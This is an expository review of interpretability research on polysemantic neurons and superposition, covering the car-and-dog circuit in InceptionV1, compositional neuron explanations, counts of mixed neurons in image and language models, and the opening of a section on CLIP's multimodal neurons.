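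*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) gives the clearest result supporting the view that these neurons are noise. The study removed neurons it classed as uninterpretable from a ResNet-18. Removing half of the neurons in the second layer left accuracy at 71.54%, compared with 71.63% for the intact network and 68.96% when the removed neurons were chosen at random. But the study chose neurons because no other neuron shared their concept, not because they responded to several unrelated concepts. It also trained a new classifier on the output of the reduced network, which could have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

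## A car detector spread across dog detectors, 2020

Deleting a neuron shows how much a network depends on it, but not where its responses come from or what later layers do with them. The weights contain that information, but researchers at the time rarely looked at weights beyond the first layer. Olah and colleagues at OpenAI examined these deeper weights in *Zoom In* (March 2020), the introduction to a series of articles that mostly studied InceptionV1. They traced a car detector into the next layer and found that its output went to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. The compression reading of mixed neurons in modern image networks comes from this suggestion.

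### Features, circuits and the doubts about them

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called deliberately speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in a layer, which are often but not always single neurons. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as small algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They compared these to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which held up and one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

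Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some studies had suggested that image networks respond mostly to textures or small local patterns. Morcos and colleagues had found that neurons that responded mainly to one class mattered no more than other neurons, and others argued that people had misread neurons that looked interpretable. Olah and colleagues thought the disagreement was partly about language, since people had no clear way to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that usually fires when the object is present.

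Their answer rested mainly on experience. After thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, they believed that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk for a computer vision conference, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. These figures don't show how many of the other 7,000 had resisted explanation and how many nobody had studied closely yet.

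Olah compared an unexplained network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. The neurons are the variables and the weights are the code that connects them. If someone works out that three neurons stand for wheels, windows and cars, the weights between them might amount to a line such as

car = ReLU(wheel + window − 1)

which fires only when both parts are present. Without the names, the same line is just arithmetic. Reverse engineering a network therefore has two steps, understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them.

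A polysemantic neuron interferes with both. Suppose its activation is the sum of five unrelated features, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅, and it feeds the next neuron through a weight w. The next neuron then receives

wf₁ + wf₂ + wf₃ + wf₄ + wf₅

so one weight has to serve all five features. If the second neuron also has five meanings, the weight stands for the 25 connections that Olah and colleagues warned about. It might be positive because wheels are evidence of cars, with the other 24 connections as side effects, but the number itself does not show this. A third such neuron in the chain brings the number of possible paths to 125. The researchers thought people could still study mixed neurons by describing each kind of input separately, but called them a major challenge for the whole project.

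### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

Two of the circuits in *Zoom In* end in neurons that respond to more than one kind of input. The first concerns dogs. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds and uses many neurons to do so.

Before tracing such a circuit, the researchers had to establish what its neurons detect. One neuron in layer mixed4b fires for photographs of dogs, but the photographs alone do not show whether it detects heads, snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. In the talk, Olah argued that "dog head" is the better description because the neuron's optimized image combines a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head.

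The circuit that Olah and colleagues described spans four layers, three of which contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The weights between two neurons in a convolutional network form a small grid, for example five by five, which shows where in the picture the earlier feature has to appear. For neurons that detect a head together with a neck, the grids show that the head counts only if it is on the correct side of the neck. Negative weights also connect the two pathways, so evidence for a left-facing head reduces the response of the right-facing detectors.

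After that, neurons that receive positive weights from both pathways respond to a head facing either way. The positive regions of the two grids extend from the centre in different directions, so that snouts pointing left and right can end up at the same point. In a much simplified form, with l and r as the evidence for each direction, the circuit is

L = ReLU(l − r)
R = ReLU(r − l)
head = ReLU(L + R)

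The final neuron's activation is 1 if only l or only r is 1, and 0 if both are 1, because they cancel. Olah and colleagues noted that the real circuit partly resembles this rule, although some information about heads also reaches the later neurons by more direct routes.

The researchers called this pattern "unioning over cases". It surprised them because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of direction. Olah's talk also gave some causal evidence for the separate pathways. He reported that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The final neuron is multifaceted but not polysemantic.

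### From one car detector to several dog detectors

The second circuit begins with a neuron in mixed4c, number 447 in the diagram by Olah and colleagues. Its weights from mixed4b make it activate strongly when the patch of the picture it covers has car windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The researchers considered it a pure car detector.

In the next layer, mixed4d, the car feature was spread over neurons that seemed to be mainly detecting other things, particularly dogs. The diagram connects the car detector to three of these neurons, numbers 417, 277 and 241. The researchers had expected mixed4d to have a pure car detector too.

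Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c and mixed them only afterwards. They contrasted this with a case in which the network could not easily detect cars without also detecting dogs. For example, headlights and eyes might excite the same early neurons, and the later layers might never separate them. A neuron that responded to both cars and dogs would then result from the network's failure to tell them apart.

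The word "deliberate" is figurative, because training adjusts weights and has no intentions. The circuit shows that the mixing was avoidable, since the previous layer had a separate car detector, but training still produced weights that connect that detector to dog detectors. This is stronger evidence than the pictures of the cat and car neuron in mixed4e, which show what excites that neuron but not whether the network had separate detectors for cats and cars in earlier layers.

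### What weights can show that images cannot

The weights are most useful as evidence against the idea that the mixed4d neurons detect some property shared by dogs and cars. If a dog detector fired for cars because hubcaps look like eyes, its response should come from neurons that detect eyes or shiny discs. Instead, at least part of the response comes from a neuron that requires wheels below windows, an arrangement dogs do not have.

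However, the dog head neuron also has separate inputs, so separate inputs alone don't prove that a neuron is mixed. One difference is that the dog head neuron's two pathways mirror each other, which anyone can check in the weights without deciding what the pathways mean. Wheels and windows have no comparable connection to a dog's snout. But many things that belong to one concept, such as the inside and outside of a cinema, would also lack mirrored circuits.

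A neuron's outgoing weights could provide a better test. If a neuron represents a dog's head facing either way, later neurons can use its activation as it is. If it represents both dogs and cars, a later neuron that detects only dogs has to remove the effect of cars, for instance by subtracting the activation of another neuron that cars excite. Later layers should therefore treat the two kinds of input alike under abstraction, at least for some purposes, and separate them under compression. Olah and colleagues used outgoing weights to support their account of curve detectors, which feed into later detectors of circles and spirals. For the car circuit, they showed how the car feature enters the dog detectors but not how later layers separate it from the dog features.

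### Two neurons and three features

A small example shows how it could get out. Suppose two neurons mainly detect two breeds, dog A and dog B, and a pure car detector in the previous layer adds its output to both:

a₁ = dog A + car
a₂ = dog B + car

Dog A then produces the activations (1, 0), dog B produces (0, 1) and a car produces (1, 1). The layer represents three features with two neurons. Three neurons in the next layer can recover them:

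car = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)
dog A = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)
dog B = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)

| In the picture | a₁ | a₂ | Read as car | Read as dog A | Read as dog B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and dog A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with cats, cars and boats, the next layer detects each feature correctly when it appears alone, but two together produce the same output as the third. Here, when both breeds of dog appear, it detects a car and neither dog. Later layers can't correct this because they receive the same input for two dogs as for a car. The error is smaller when a car appears with one dog, since the network detects both and only overestimates the car. If each breed appears independently in 1% of pictures, both appear together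 in only one picture out of 10,000, so sharing neurons between the car and the dogs adds little error overall.

The example depends on ReLU. The car's activations are the sum of the two dogs' activations. If the next layer only computed a weighted sum of its inputs, its response to a car would equal its response to dog A plus its response to dog B, so it could not respond to the car and ignore both dogs. Subtracting 1 and then applying ReLU, which sets negative results to zero, avoids this problem but makes the reading depend on the strength of the activations. A very clear dog A with activations of (2, 0) gives a false car reading of 1, and a faint car at (0.5, 0.5) gives no reading.

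Spreading the car over more neurons makes errors less frequent. With three dog neurons and a car at (1, 1, 1), the next layer can compute the car as ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2), and each dog as its own neuron's activation minus half the sum of the other two. Two dogs together each register at half strength, but a false car now requires all three. This may be one advantage of spreading a feature over several neurons instead of adding it to a single one. In the original example, a car at (1, 0) would be indistinguishable from dog A.

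*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a similar arrangement in a small language model. Three neurons responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many other phrases, some perhaps more strongly, but those other phrases were different for each neuron. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words the researchers observed.

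### Almost perpendicular directions

A footnote in *Zoom In* gives a geometric reason why a layer might hold many more features than neurons. An n-dimensional space can contain only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Olah and colleagues did not derive this, but a standard derivation is short.

Build each direction by choosing +1 or −1 at random for every neuron and dividing by √n so that its length is 1. The cosine between two such directions is an average of n random signs, so it is usually close to 0. The probability that it is further from 0 than some tolerance ε is at most

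2 exp(−nε²/2)

With N directions there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is therefore less than N² exp(−nε²/2), which is no more than 1 as long as

N ≤ exp(nε²/4)

So at least one set of that many directions must stay within the tolerance. With 500 neurons and a tolerance of 0.3, which allows angles as small as about 73 degrees, the formula guarantees about 77,000 directions. With 1,000 neurons it guarantees almost six billion, because doubling the number of neurons squares the guaranteed number of directions.

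However, a layer cannot use that many features at once. When a network measures a feature's strength along its direction, every other active feature with a cosine of 0.3 to that direction adds or subtracts up to 0.3 of its own strength. One such feature causes little error, but ten together could outweigh the feature being measured.

The footnote also describes a more favourable situation than the two-neuron example. In that example, the car's direction is at 45 degrees to each dog's, a cosine of about 0.71, so ReLU is needed to separate them. A feature spread equally over k neurons has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them. For the three dog detectors in the diagram, the cosine would be about 0.58, and lowering it to 0.2 would take 25 neurons. Either the real car feature involves many more neurons than the diagram shows, or the network needs something other than near-perpendicular directions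 to keep cars and dogs apart.

### How much the car circuit supports

The evidence for superposition in *Zoom In* comes from one circuit in one network. Olah and colleagues called superposition a recurring pattern and said they had seen such patterns throughout InceptionV1 and in other models, but they did not show a second example or count how often it occurs. They also gave evidence, which they called anecdotal, that different networks develop the same features, but it concerned curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, not mixed neurons.

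There is also a technical reason for caution about the weights. Many of the connections the researchers studied pass through a narrow intermediate step, which reduces a layer's channels to a smaller set of numbers before the network applies a grid of weights to them. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one grid for each pair of neurons, and acknowledged that this ignores a ReLU in between. Because the intermediate step is narrow, training cannot set all the multiplied weights independently. If the car detector reaches the dog detectors this way, part of the connection could be a side effect of the narrow step. That would still be compression, but imposed by the network's designers, so it would be weaker evidence about whether mixed4d itself is short of neurons.

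Olah and colleagues wrote that a circuit spreads a feature over many neurons "presumably" to fit more features into a limited number of neurons, and that they believed this frees neurons for more important tasks. It makes sense that dogs would have priority, since the network has about a hundred breeds to distinguish. But mixed4c had room for a pure car detector, and the researchers did not explain why mixed4d, one layer later, should have had less. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, a version of InceptionV1 with a wider mixed4d, or one trained on photographs with fewer dog breeds, should be more likely to keep a pure car detector there. They did not report testing this. In the talk later that year, Olah still listed why polysemantic neurons form as an open question.

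They also did not measure whether later layers recover the features. They argued that the network can accurately retrieve the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not occur together, but did not report how often the two occur together in ImageNet or identify a later neuron that separates them. InceptionV1 can recognize cars, so the information must reach the output, but it could travel through neurons not shown in the diagram. Setting the weights from the car detector to the three dog detectors to zero would have tested this directly. If the network relies on that route, it should become worse at recognizing cars, and its accuracy on dogs should stay the same or improve slightly. The team edited the dog head circuit in this way, and the results supported their account. The "social security" result comes closer to a test of retrieval, but the researchers added up the activations themselves,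 so it shows that the information was recoverable, not that the model recovered it in the same way.

The circuit is also compatible with the wrong-unit reading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that rotating a set of perpendicular features makes individual neurons polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions for every feature, and that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare dimensions. The car feature could therefore be spread over several neurons in mixed4d and still have a direction that no other feature overlaps. Ruling this out would require a nearly complete count of the layer's features, which nobody has.

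In 2020, Olah and colleagues used "superposition" to name the spreading they had observed, and gave saving neurons as the probable reason for it. Later authors made having more features than neurons part of the definition. By that standard, the car circuit is only a possible case of superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a related distinction, treating mixed neurons as something researchers observe and superposition as one of several possible explanations. Elhage and colleagues were also cautious in 2022, writing that they suspected superposition might exist in real networks.

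### Remedies and early reactions

Olah and colleagues proposed two ways to deal with polysemantic neurons. One was to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one in which every neuron is pure. In the two-neuron example, this would mean replacing a₁ and a₂ with three neurons for dog A, dog B and the car. The other was to train networks so that mixed neurons do not form. They saw both as close to existing research on disentangling, which tries to make a network represent different properties separately. But they noted that this research mostly dealt with known properties, in networks that generate data.

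If compression is the right explanation, unfolding a network requires more neurons, and nobody knows in advance how many. A network whose features are not allowed to share neurons has to be larger or give up some features. *Zoom In* did not include an algorithm for either remedy. In 2024, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders, a later form of unfolding, to InceptionV1, but only to layers before those of the car circuit. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* used a more modest method that split one mixed neuron at a time and left the network unchanged.

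Some early readers saw the car circuit as a success for the method. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item from 2020, listed the "car + dog superposition neurons" with the curve and dog head circuits as substantive evidence that people can understand circuits. This is fair in that the researchers could follow the car feature into the next layer. But they could do so because they started from a pure car neuron, and the same circuit shows that a feature with its own neuron in one layer can be spread across dog detectors in the next.

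Other readers were more doubtful. One objected that very deep networks seem to adjust their data gradually over many layers, which looks less like a series of steps people could follow. Another asked whether researchers might explain 95% of a network and still miss something important in the other 5%.

Someone who examined mixed4d one neuron at a time would find several dog detectors with an odd secondary response to cars, and might never list "car" among the layer's features. In the talk, Olah asked whether networks contain hidden features that nobody notices because they are always small parts of many neurons. Olah also asked how widespread polysemantic neurons are and whether researchers could detect them without a person inspecting each one.

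## Counts of neurons that mix unrelated concepts, from 2020

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier and judged that 31% responded to unrelated things. A later count in the same kind of network found about 85%, and studies of language models report averages of roughly two to five patterns per neuron. These figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

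### Describing a neuron with a formula

Network Dissection gave each neuron at most one label, but Mu and Andreas allowed descriptions that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. "Cat OR car" covers every pixel with either label, and "water AND NOT blue" covers pixels labelled water but not blue. They scored each description with Network Dissection's overlap score.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels. Cats and cars each cover 500 pixels, never the same ones, and the neuron is active on 400 pixels of each. The scores are

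cat: 400 / (1,000 + 500 − 400) = 400 / 1,100 = 0.36

cat OR car: 800 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 800) = 800 / 1,200 = 0.67

Either label alone could score at most 0.5, even if the neuron responded to every pixel with that label, because the other half of the neuron's activity would still lower the score.

Mu and Andreas had 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. There are more than a billion three-label formulas alone, so the researchers used beam search, which starts with the ten best single labels, joins each to other labels in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results and repeats. This method can miss a good formula whose parts score badly on their own.

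They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. As in Network Dissection, a neuron counted as active only where its activation was in its top 0.5%. The average score rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. With one label, neuron 106 was labeled "bullring". Its longer formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the neuron detects sports grounds more generally.

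Longer formulas also score higher for a less interesting reason. Let I and U be the top and bottom of the fraction. Adding a concept with OR brings in n more active pixels and m more inactive ones, and the score becomes

(I + n) / (U + m)

Adding a concept raises the score whenever n/m is larger than the old score. At a score of 0.67, a new concept must add at least two active pixels for every three inactive ones. At 0.06, about the average for a single label, six active pixels per hundred inactive ones are enough. A neuron can therefore be inactive on more than 90% of a concept that appears in its formula. The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce, but a formula with many ORs does not show that the neuron responds strongly to every concept in it.

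### What 128 neurons responded to

Because the formulas alone were not enough, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 of the 512 neurons together with their formulas. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 were polysemantic, which they defined as firing for at least some unrelated concepts.

| Judgement | Neurons | Share of the 128 | Example from the same layer |
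|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts look alike and are related in words | 50 | 39% | Kinds of tower |
| Concepts look alike but are not related in words | 28 | 22% | Cradles, buses and fire escapes |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | 8% | Water or rivers that are not blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | Bookcases and fire stations |

With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the 31% by about eight percentage points in either direction. The effect of the researchers' judgement is harder to estimate, but their appendix gives some idea of it. It covers the first 40 neurons of the layer and labels at least 13 of them "polysemantic", which agrees with the main count. Mu and Andreas could have classed some of these as coherent. One is a neuron for beds and shelves, but its formula begins with children's rooms, dorm rooms and youth hostels, which tend to have both. Another responds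 to columns and chandeliers, and its formula lists courthouses, throne rooms and ballrooms. They did class a neuron for islands, grass and water as coherent.

### Neurons whose concepts only look alike

The 28 neurons in the second row of the table are easy to mistake for mixed ones. The images show that one of them detects vertical rails, but its label is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The set of labels has no word for vertical rails, so the search combined the names of objects that have them. This confirms the abstraction reading in a simple case, since the inputs share a visible property and only the labels are mixed.

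Classifying these neurons by their formulas alone would add them to the polysemantic group, raising it to 68 of the 128 neurons, or 53%. Any automatic method that compares the meanings of labels instead of the images has the same problem.

A richer vocabulary would not remove the problem entirely. Neuron 32 responds to red things, and "red" was one of the available labels. It was the best single label, with a score of 0.045, but the search found a formula that scored 0.069 by listing fire stations, bullrings, boxing rings, throne rooms, telephone booths and buses, without "red". "Red" presumably scores poorly because it also covers many red pixels that do not excite the neuron strongly. The score measures overlap with the labelled regions, so a list of examples can score higher than the property they share.

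Other look-alike groups are looser. Mu and Andreas describe one neuron as detecting "complex white structures", including ships, lighthouses, roller coasters and water towers, and another as detecting dome-like things, including cockpits, waves, tents and fountains. Resemblances this loose are easier to find after the fact. Bookcases and fire stations might both count as grids of rectangles, especially since that neuron's formula also includes garage doors and video shops. The neuron would then belong with the vertical rails, and the 31% would be slightly too high. The 31% would be too low if the things grouped as "complex white structures" don't really look alike.

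New images could settle such cases. A picket fence should excite the first neuron if it detects vertical rails, and an office block with rows of windows should excite the second if it detects grids. Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street, and the network's classification changed to "fire escape", though this depended on the cradle's size and position. Cradles were already known to excite the first neuron, so this result would be expected whether the neuron detects rails or mixes unrelated concepts.

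### Accuracy and predictable errors

Mu and Andreas tested whether clearly described neurons go with better performance by measuring the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate each neuron. In the scene classifier, neurons with higher overlap scores tended to have higher accuracy, but the correlation was 0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. This result is also weak evidence about mixed neurons, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated things can still score well if its formula includes both.

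In a second network the relationship was reversed, with a correlation of −0.60. This network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Many of its best-described neurons were shortcuts that could cause errors. One fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and its weights pushed the network towards "contradiction". Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly judged that it implied "The ladies are cooking". When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network answered "contradiction", although the first sentence leaves open whether anyone else is cooking.

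Mixed neurons produced errors that the researchers could predict from the formulas. One neuron that contributed to the output "clean room", a dust-free laboratory, also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor made the network output "clean room". This suggests that the neuron's second response affects the output, which is evidence against treating that response as noise. The evidence is not conclusive, because an igloo also changes the activations of other neurons, and the researchers did not repeat the test with this neuron silenced.

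The igloo error did not appear in the other classifiers they tested, which had learned from the same collection of scenes. Many of the networks did share another error. A neuron for water that is not blue contributed to "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed their answer to "grotto". Mu and Andreas attributed the shared error to a bias in the training photographs and the igloo error to a quirk of one network. If the network had linked clean rooms and igloos because of an obvious resemblance, such as smooth white surfaces, other networks might have linked them too. The fact that they did not is weak evidence that the pairing was arbitrary.

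### From the strongest activations to all of them

The 31% count uses only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) examined every activation above zero, again in the last layer of a ResNet-18. For each neuron, they used k-means clustering to divide these activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best three-concept formula in each range.

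Five searches per neuron would have been slow, so the researchers estimated the highest score each formula could reach and skipped those that could not be the best. In a test on the usual top range, this cut the average number of formulas they had to score exactly from about 39,700 to 129, and the time per neuron from about an hour to less than two minutes.

In the weakest activation range, 93% of neurons received formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". Networks with random, untrained weights received the same kind of formula, so La Rosa and colleagues concluded that the search assigns these labels by default when the activations don't correspond to any particular concept. Default labels appeared for 37% of neurons in the second range and almost no neurons in the higher ranges.

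Some neurons responded to a single theme across the higher activation ranges. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets, in more specific settings as the activation increased. Neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and found that only about 15% responded to related concepts at every level. They counted the other 85% or so as polysemantic, but noted that the judgement is subjective and the numbers are only a rough indication.

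The share rises because a wider range brings in weaker responses. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 for cats, 5 for cars and 2 for boats, and the top 0.5% contains only cats. Judged by that range, the neuron is pure. Judged by all its activations, it responds to three things. The rule also becomes stricter with each range, because one unrelated label anywhere is enough for a neuron to fail. If each of five ranges had an independent 31% chance of looking mixed, the share of neurons that failed at least once would be

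1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

Real ranges are not independent, and La Rosa and colleagues also required the concepts to be related from one range to the next. They presumably ignored the default colour labels, because hardly any neuron could have passed otherwise. But the calculation shows that the 31% and 85% figures need not contradict each other.

The lower figure is better evidence against dismissing the mixed responses as noise, because it counts only concepts that appear among a neuron's strongest responses. Some weaker responses may be errors, like the ostrich neuron's response to lizards. The higher figure is more useful for predicting how a neuron responds to ordinary images, where most activations are not exceptionally strong. La Rosa and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which the network used several activation ranges to reach its decisions, so some weaker responses do affect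 those decisions.

Both counts depend on formulas that describe the neurons only roughly. La Rosa and colleagues found that, for the top 0.5% of activations, three-concept formulas covered an average of only about 15% of the area where a neuron was active. The remaining 85% might show unlabelled parts of the same concepts, or other concepts.

In language models, too, a mixed neuron may respond to different concepts at different strengths. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes research in which different concepts activated mixed neurons at different levels, with little overlap. A list of the texts that activate such a neuron most would tend to show only one of its concepts.

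### Patterns per neuron in a language model

Text has no labelled pixels, so researchers usually collect the passages that excite a neuron and look for patterns in them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did this for a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer contains a feed-forward block with 4,096 neurons. With constants left out, the block computes

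output = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the input to the block. The list of weights kᵢ, which Geva and colleagues call a key, determines what neuron i responds to, so counting the neuron's patterns means studying its key. When the neuron fires, it adds the list vᵢ, called its value, to the output.

The researchers drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. They ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model, so "I love dogs" gave three inputs: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. A graduate student in language processing then described every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25, and classified each one as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

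Every neuron had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. Most patterns in the lower nine layers were shallow, while semantic patterns were more common in the upper seven. To check this difference, the researchers removed single words from the openings that most activated 1,600 neurons. Removing the last word changed activation less in the upper layers, which is what they expected if neurons there depend less on particular words.

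The patterns recorded for a neuron can be closely related, so the average of 3.6 is not a count of unrelated concepts. Geva and colleagues print all 25 openings for one neuron in the fifth layer, for which the annotator recorded two patterns. Twenty-one of the openings end with the word "press", and four concern the press or the news. Three of those four also end with "press".

The same list shows how a count can understate the number of meanings. Some of the openings are about pressing a button, some about journalists, and one about a wrestling move called a Gorilla press. The annotator counted these as one pattern because they all end in "press". Counting meanings would have given at least three. Neither count is wrong, because a neuron that detects the word "press" responds to a single feature, and the word has several meanings.

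Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard automatic polysemanticity scores to inputs containing words with several meanings. For the neurons that the scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word and did not involve truly different concepts. This percentage applies only to inputs with such words, so researchers cannot use it to correct counts made on ordinary text.

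Some of the 3.6 patterns may also be coincidences. Geva and colleagues thought three occurrences in 25 were unlikely to arise by chance, but they had only one annotator per neuron and did not include random lists for comparison. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators often saw patterns in random lists, even under a stricter standard that required a pattern to occur in at least three of ten sentences.

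Neurons that mix unrelated concepts may still be interpretable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to the feed-forward neurons that Geva and colleagues studied and concludes that they are only slightly harder to understand than the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

### One neuron, four kinds of text

Geva and colleagues counted patterns in one list per neuron, drawn from the model's training articles. Bolukbasi and colleagues made four lists per neuron, each from a different collection, to test whether a neuron's apparent meaning would hold across different texts. The collections held 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages used for question answering, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia in general and 198,085 from online novels. The researchers recorded BERT's final layer at a marker that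 stands for the whole sentence, and took each neuron's top ten sentences from each collection. The annotators knew which collection each list came from.

In text from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about songs, but in each of the other sources it seemed to detect something else. The average of 2.5 patterns per neuron counts such differences between sources, so it is not comparable with the 3.6 patterns that Geva and colleagues found within single lists.

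The researchers traced the effect partly to the texts themselves. A simple linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's 768 numbers. The collections therefore occupy different regions of the activation space, and the sentences furthest along any direction will differ between regions. Activation levels often differed too, and the ranges for a neuron's top ten sentences in two collections overlapped only 38% of the time. The sentences that seem to show a neuron's main meaning in one collection may therefore activate it only moderately by the standard of another.

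A few unusual sentences also recurred in the top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of questions, so unusual sentences were not its only cause.

Some neurons did have a consistent meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. The trend ran in the same direction in all four collections for only about 1.6% of pairs. By chance, about 1.7% would show a steady trend in one collection and almost none would in all four, so chance doesn't explain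 the consistent cases. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are a poor way to find these cases, because those sentences may share other concepts too.

The 2.5 patterns are a reason to doubt any count from one collection, but they are not an estimate of polysemanticity either, since random directions in BERT's final layer showed the same illusion. A neuron can seem to respond to only one concept because the collection lacks the texts or photographs that would reveal its other responses. This applies to the scene photographs of Mu and Andreas as much as to Wikipedia.

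### Counting with the help of language models

Recent studies automate more of the work, but they have not settled on one definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses a particularly broad one. It selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to each class of text, and counts any neuron selected for more than one class as polysemantic. For IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the two selections overlapped by more than 60%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 30%. Positive and negative reviews are also both about films, so a neuron that detects mentions of actors would count as polysemantic.

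Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, tried to separate a neuron's concepts by clustering descriptions of what triggers it. They studied four layers each in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, three openly available language models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect web pages and chatbot conversations that strongly activate the neuron, and have GPT-4o write broad descriptions of what they have in common.
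2. Have GPT-4o split the descriptions into single conditions, each of the form "This neuron activates when ...".
3. Convert the conditions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, group similar ones with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and keep one condition from each cluster.
4. Rewrite each of these up to five times, keeping the version from which another model best predicts the neuron's activations on new text.

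The third step addresses a problem from 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues had to set the number of facets by hand. Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in Llama, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Rewriting the descriptions improved the predictions throughout. In Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52, so the final descriptions still leave much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

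The clusters counted in these averages are often related. Neuron 8893 in Llama's fifth layer has six final descriptions, all about program code: odd symbols, plus signs that mark added lines, the "#" that begins a comment, faulty code, unfinished code and the start of a comment line. A person might call these one broad concept. The first step also produced a better candidate for an unrelated response, mentions of calculation, but the final list omits it.

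Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these may well respond to more kinds of text than neurons that rarely fire. This selection also makes the difference between Llama and the smaller models hard to interpret, as does having only three models.

*NeuronScope* calls polysemanticity widespread but does not report what share of neurons is polysemantic. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also writes several descriptions for each neuron, then scores how much they differ in meaning. One neuron in GPT-2 XL received separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. With a graded score, researchers don't have to classify each neuron as pure or mixed, but calculating the percentage of mixed neurons would require a cut-off for how different two concepts must be. The survey *Understanding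 AI from the Inside* (2026) says neurons "often" respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The 31% and 85% figures come from one layer of a small image classifier, and nobody has shown that either applies to a current language model.

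## CLIP's multimodal neurons, 2021

Some of the neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names, such as cradles and fire escapes. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described neurons in CLIP, an image recognition system that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. These neurons respond to things that look nothing alike but have related meanings. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". They are the strongest evidence for the abstraction reading, although the researchers also found neurons in CLIP that seemed to mix unrelated concepts.

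### Learning from captions

CLIP has an image network and a text network. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar a picture and a caption are. Training raises each picture's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. To classify a new photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the category whose caption is most similar to the photograph.

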